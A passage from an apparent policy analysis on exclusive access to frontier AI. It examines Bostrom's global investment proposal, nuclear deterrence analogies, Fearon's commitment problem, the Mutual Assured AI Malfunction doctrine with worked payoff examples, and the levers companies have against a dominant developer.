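Bostrom proposes to spread ownership of AI companies around the world and let the companies decide who gets access to their systems. Under his open global investment model, people and governments everywhere could buy shares in the leading AI companies. The host government would still regulate the companies and could block a dangerous product. It would promise not to nationalise them, and the companies could put data centres in several countries to make that promise harder to break.

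This addresses the last row of the bargaining table. A seizure would hurt powerful investors at home and abroad, giving them a reason to resist it. Foreign governments could share in the profits instead of starting a rival project. Bostrom also argues that ownership would be more equal than under a national project. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything, world share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An AI project owned equally by Americans and by nobody else would score about 0.96.

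But shareholders too might vote to withhold access if in-house use earned more than selling it. Ordinary shareholders might also have little say. Bostrom's example includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each, so founders who owned 1 per cent of a company in such shares would control 91 per cent of the votes if everyone else had one vote per share. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but existing founders would have to agree. In one version of his proposal, governments also help a single company to gain a large lead, which would make exclusive access more likely.

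### Misuse and concentration

The case for restricting access rests on the risk that one malicious user among millions could cause a disaster, for example by using a model to help make a biological weapon. The good intentions of the other users would not undo the damage. A developer can give more people access later, but it can't recall published weights. A few vetted institutions are also easier to monitor than the whole world. On this view, concentration is dangerous but manageable, because courts, voters and competitors can still constrain the people with access.

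People who favour wider access doubt that those constraints would last. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but warns against a "permissioned frontier" where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. He argues that safety depends on people finding and correcting one another's mistakes, which outsiders can't do for models they aren't allowed to study. Forethought adds that a group that had seized power with AI might keep it indefinitely, so concentration could be as irreversible as a leak.

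Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on advanced models without joining a private company. He admits that it could not match the largest developers' budgets. The commons would therefore probably not end a leader's exclusive access to the best model, but it would provide more independent experts who could help with audits.

The two sides disagree most about abilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, such as designing weapons. The case against releasing these to the public is strong, but it does not justify giving one company or one president sole control, because several institutions can share a model before the public gets it. Wide access to AI for strategy, ordinary programming and most research carries much less risk, and the danger of exclusive use is a good reason to provide it.

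Someone still has to decide which abilities belong in which group. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses the restriction, developers can challenge it in court and Congress can overrule it. That would allow a quick response to a dangerous model and make it harder for a president to turn an emergency into lasting control. The courts would have to act quickly, though, because if a case took a year, a restriction meant to last a few weeks could outlast the model's lead.

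## Does the logic of nuclear deterrence apply?

A foreign government that fears a developer's model can't order the developer to share it or switch it off, so it has to negotiate, catch up or make threats. Nuclear deterrence is the usual example of threats that worked. Many scholars think the fear of nuclear retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from going to war with each other. Some writers hope that a similar fear could keep any country from using AI to dominate the others.

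### Five conditions

Deterrence means discouraging an action by convincing someone that it would do them more harm than good. Nuclear deterrence does this by threatening retaliation, and it works best under five conditions. Each side has weapons that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines. Each side knows roughly what weapons the other has. A victim can tell who attacked, for example by using radar to trace a missile to its launch site. Both sides know which acts would bring retaliation. Retaliation would do so much damage that no gain could outweigh it.

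The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter an attacker who doubts it would be carried out, because the damage would be so great. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would gain 100 from a successful surprise attack and lose 10,000 if the victim retaliated. Even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation would outweigh the gain. The owner of an AI project has much less to lose. If dominance were worth 100 and the owner would lose only the 30 it had spent if a rival wrecked the project, it would go ahead unless it thought the chance of losing the project was above 77 per cent.

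| Condition | Rival states with AI projects | Rival AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A force that survives attack | A wrecked data centre can't hit back, but the state still has its armed forces | Companies have no armed forces |
| Visible capabilities | Satellites show data centres but not the software inside | Anyone can test a released model, but not a withheld one |
| Identifiable attackers | Clear for missile strikes, often unclear for hacking | Clear for price cuts and lawsuits, often unclear for theft |
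| A clear line not to cross | States have agreed on none, and AI improves gradually | Keeping a model in-house is generally legal |
| Losses that no gain can repay | Only if sabotage leads to a major war | No, since shareholders can lose only what they invested |

Countries that already have nuclear weapons would keep their ordinary deterrent, whatever happened in AI. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop every missile. The attacker could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random or disconnect them from computer networks. If Fearon is right, a country far ahead in AI could become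 much richer than a nuclear-armed rival but could not safely invade it. That would rule out the most extreme kind of dominance, at least over nuclear powers.

Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might attack while it still believed they would work.

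### The American nuclear monopoly

During most of the Cold War, both sides had the bomb. Exclusive access to powerful AI would be more like the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the first nuclear test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. The United States did not share the bomb, and a 1946 law ended cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build it. But the United States did not conquer or disarm the Soviet Union, and its monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

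One explanation is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, Strategic Air Command's atomic-armed bombers were the country's main striking force, but the command had at first struggled to work out how to use its few bombs. Soviet defences might have shot down many of the bombers. Even if a war had destroyed several Soviet cities, the very large Soviet army could still have controlled much of Europe.

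Another explanation is that Americans thought it wrong to strike first. The historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war was widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it clashed with an American ideal of never striking first. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, describes two contradictory views of the bomb by 1949, as a weapon suited to aggressors and as a cheap way to keep order in the post-war world. *Containing the Atom* argues that American practice in these early years allowed a tradition of nuclear non-use to develop.

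The bomb was also hard to use in bargaining, because few disputes were serious enough to make a threat to destroy Moscow believable. It may still have influenced Soviet leaders, since they did fear it, and nobody knows what they would have done without that fear.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If the United States held back because it had too few bombs, an AI leader might be less restrained, since it can copy a finished model onto all its chips at once. If the United States held back because of moral objections to striking first, such objections might not restrain a company that wins one market after another, because it never has to decide to strike. An AI model can also earn money every day, whereas a bomb is useful only for threatening or destroying.

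Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* also describes forecasts of when other countries would get the bomb as a crucial driver of policy. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take the Soviet Union 20 years. A leader has more reason to use a monopoly quickly if they expect to lose it within months than if they expect it to last that long.

### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

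The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by building its own bomb. A country that expected to fall permanently behind might prefer to fight while it still had a chance. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) traces such preventive wars to a commitment problem.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that everything two states disagree about is worth 10 a year, or 100 in total if they discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 10 per cent chance next year. The winner would get everything, and each side would lose 20 from the fighting.

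If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 − 20 = 40. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most this year's 10. Next year a war would bring the declining state only 10 − 20 = −10, so it could no longer demand anything by threatening war. It therefore attacks. Yet both sides would do better by sharing everything equally. Each would get 50, whereas the declining state can expect 40 from the war and the rising state only 20. The rising state would promise an equal share, but it would have no reason to keep the promise a year later.

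In Fearon's model, the two states know each other's strength and intentions perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even though it doesn't expect an invasion. One of his examples is Germany in 1914, whose leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russian military power was growing. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, and he cites another scholar's finding that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause war.

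Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism can cause war over anything that affects the two sides' future bargaining power. Exclusive access to advanced AI could affect it more than almost any piece of territory. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance at over 50 per cent that a country with sole possession of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) would gain a decisive strategic advantage. By definition, no other country could then make it honour earlier treaties. Rivals that might otherwise accept a share of its new wealth therefore can't trust it to keep sharing.

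A rising state can reduce the danger by giving away some of its future strength. In the 18th and 19th centuries, powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. The data-centre deals that Leicht proposed could have a similar effect, since the host countries could switch off part of the leader's computing power. But the leader would have to put enough of its chips abroad to make a difference, which would mean accepting a smaller lead.

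### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally fire missiles at data centres.

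They expected something like this to happen anyway and wanted states to make it safer. States would tell each other which projects they considered threatening, agree on inspections and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to destroy a dangerous AI project before its owner can use it, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reject the objection that sabotage lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation.

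A simple game with two moves shows when such a threat is believable. The leading state first decides whether to make a bid for dominance. Its rival sees the bid and decides whether to sabotage it. Let *r* be the chance that the bid succeeds, *s* the share of that chance that sabotage would remove, *D* the rival's loss if the bid succeeds, and *C* the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Without sabotage, the rival's expected loss is *rD*. With it, the expected loss is *r*(1 − *s*)*D* + *C*. Sabotage pays when

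*r* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

If *r* is 0.3, *s* is 0.5 and *D* is 100 (all invented values), sabotage is worth 15 to the rival. The rival benefits overall if the drawbacks of sabotage amount to 10, but not if they amount to 20.

The leader can work this out before it moves. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leader and the bid costs 20. If sabotage would cost the rival 20, the leader expects none. Its bid then has a 30 per cent chance of success and is worth 30 − 20 = 10, so it goes ahead. If sabotage would cost the rival only 10, the leader expects it. The chance of success falls to 15 per cent and the bid is worth 15 − 20 = −5, so the leader holds back and the rival never has to carry out its threat.

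But a believable threat may still fail to deter the leader. If making the bid lowers the leader's payoff by only 10, the leader still gains 5 overall even with sabotage, so it goes ahead and the rival attacks.

The leader can also threaten the rival. If it convinced the rival that it would retaliate, it might raise *C* from 10 to 20 and make sabotage unattractive. A nuclear-armed leader could make missile strikes on its data centres look extremely dangerous. Ordinary nuclear deterrence would then protect a bid for economic dominance, even if it still prevented the leader from invading anyone.

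### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that the prospect of sabotage would make a leader stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or a rival carries it out. It may therefore lose little by continuing until somebody attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then. The leader would have to spend money protecting its project, and could lower its risk by avoiding the most dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, others would know its intentions. This reply is reasonable, but slowing a determined leader is a more modest aim than preventing dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects deterrence to slow AI progress without stopping it permanently.

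The leader also has to believe the threat. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi notes that countries such as North Korea correctly bet that nobody would use enough force to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is harder to define than a bomb, so a government could more easily pretend that nothing alarming was happening. He also questions what a few months' delay would achieve. He expects sabotage by human agents to become harder as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors.

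Good security also weakens deterrence by sabotage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stand-off based on sabotage needs AI projects secure enough to keep models away from criminals, but not so secure that rival states can't watch and disrupt them. A developer that protects itself well against thieves lowers *s* for rival states too. If *s* fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example, sabotage would be worth only 9 to the rival, which would no longer accept a loss of 10 to carry it out. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once hacking and other sabotage stopped working, only missile threats would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

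People also disagree about where to draw the line. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw it at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without people. A critic they cite, David Abecassis, objects that such research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that a threat can work without an exact line. For example, no country has blacked out the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Unlike a blackout, though, a company's move to automated research could happen without any visible change outside the building.

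They add that a threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out. The leader can fear losing a project without knowing who would sabotage it, and secrecy may help the saboteur avoid retaliation. But if a training run fails for no obvious reason, the leader may blame a software bug. The leader can learn from an attack which activities to stop only if it knows that it was attacked and why.

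*The jackpot jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* goes further and claims that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. That can't be right for a simple game like the one above, which has an equilibrium for each of the costs considered. But the equilibrium may involve an attack, as it does when the leader's bid has a low cost. The essay's more serious objection is that uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

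### What secrecy does to the game

So far, the rival has known *r*, the leader's chance of success. Suppose instead that it knows only that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.5. If *s* is 0.5 and *D* is 100, sabotage is then worth between 5 and 25.

If every value of *r* is equally likely, the average benefit is still 15. At a cost of 10, the rival attacks, but in a quarter of cases *r* is below 0.2 and it would have done better to wait. At a cost of 20, it waits, but in a quarter of cases *r* is above 0.4 and it should have attacked, because the leader has a good chance of dominance that an attack would reduce. Secrecy can therefore lead to both needless attacks and fatal inaction.

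Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways American spies could misjudge China's progress. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new model design that needs far fewer of them. DeepSeek's R1 had already surprised senior American officials in this way. Spying on many laboratories at once is also difficult, and a country that catches a spy can't easily tell whether the spy came to monitor its progress or steal its model.

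Withholding a model makes these mistakes more likely. When a developer sells its best model, foreign governments can test it. When it keeps the model in-house, they have to rely on spies, satellite pictures of data centres and the developer's own statements. Those statements may mislead in either direction. A developer wants to look harmless to foreign governments but far ahead to investors, and a boast meant to raise money might alarm a foreign intelligence agency.

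A leader with a weak project would like to prove that it poses no threat, but a leader with a strong one would make the same claim. Proof may also require giving away an advantage. Fearon describes how Russia expected to beat Japan easily in 1904, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake without revealing how it planned to win. An AI developer that let foreign inspectors examine its methods might similarly help the inspectors' country catch up.

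More information doesn't always prevent conflict. The rival would not attack even at a cost of 10 if it learned that *r* was 0.1, but would attack even at a cost of 20 if it learned that *r* was 0.5. Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious than the average figure implies. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking large risks over a danger they can't measure.

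### Later variants

Some later proposals keep the threat of sabotage but add institutions. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* combines MAIM with earlier ideas for central international control of AI. An international institution with inspectors could reduce the problem of secrecy, although each country would have to let the inspectors see valuable secrets.

Others try to make the threat unnecessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* relies on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become better at withstanding a rival's AI-enabled attacks, however fast AI advances. Such resilience lowers *D* in the inequality. If a rival's success would harm a country by 50 instead of 100, sabotage would be worth only 7.5 to that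 country, and it would have less reason to start a conflict. But resilience against cyberattacks would do little about a rival economy that was outgrowing everyone else's.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example by using distinct hardware. Members might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets. But if a developer became dominant through ordinary business, the dangerous model would look civilian.

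Shared risks might also make restraint more attractive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. In the example where the leader expected to gain 5 despite sabotage, suppose the bid also carried a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would reduce the leader's payoff by 100. The leader would then expect to lose 5 and would hold back. This works only if the leader takes the risk seriously.

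### What can companies threaten?

MAIM is a theory about states, but many of the data centres that foreign governments might attack belong to private companies. A developer that automated its research in secret could become a target even if its own government didn't know. Other developers can't lawfully hack or bomb it, but they can cut prices, publish their own models, go to court or ask a government to act.

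Price cuts hurt a developer that sells access. Suppose the leader earns 30 a year from its API and 40 from in-house businesses. A price war might eliminate the 30, but the leader would keep its model and the 40. If it had already stopped selling access, it would lose nothing. The threat might even encourage the leader to withhold its model, since it gives up less by doing so when API profits are low.

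Openly releasing a model would reduce the leader's advantage to its lead over that model. Since publication can't be undone, the leader would have no reason to change its behaviour afterwards. A close competitor that carried out the threat to publish would be giving away its own main product.

A lawsuit can cost the leader money, and evidence from the case may reveal what it has been hiding. But courts are slow, and paying damages doesn't remove the model. Authorities can sometimes go further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A court might also order a developer to stop using secrets it stole from a competitor. These remedies require a legal violation, however, and a developer that built its model lawfully and kept it to itself may not have committed one.

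Under the sabotage inequality, these threats are weak against a bid for dominance. If a price war would remove only 5 per cent of the leader's chance of success, *s* is 0.05 and the benefit to its competitors is 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5. If five competitors share this equally, each gains 0.3. Any competitor that fought the price war would bear its own losses for a gain of 0.3, so each would prefer to let the others fight.

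A competitor can do more by appealing to government, because only a government can lawfully take over a data centre or shut it down. But the competitor can't control what officials do next. They might keep the leader's model for themselves or impose rules that hurt the competitor.

Unlike rival states, companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce. A leading developer could sell its competitors shares or sign a long-term supply agreement with them, so they would not have to rely on its goodwill. This eases the commitment problem as long as the developer remains subject to the law.

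A competitor that supplies the leader's computing power can make a stronger threat. SpaceX, for example, reportedly rents chips to Anthropic on a very large scale. If SpaceX declined to renew the contract, Anthropic could train and run less, and would have less capacity to earn revenue. But SpaceX would lose the rent, and Anthropic could look for chips elsewhere. If all the suppliers agreed to refuse Anthropic, they might break antitrust law.
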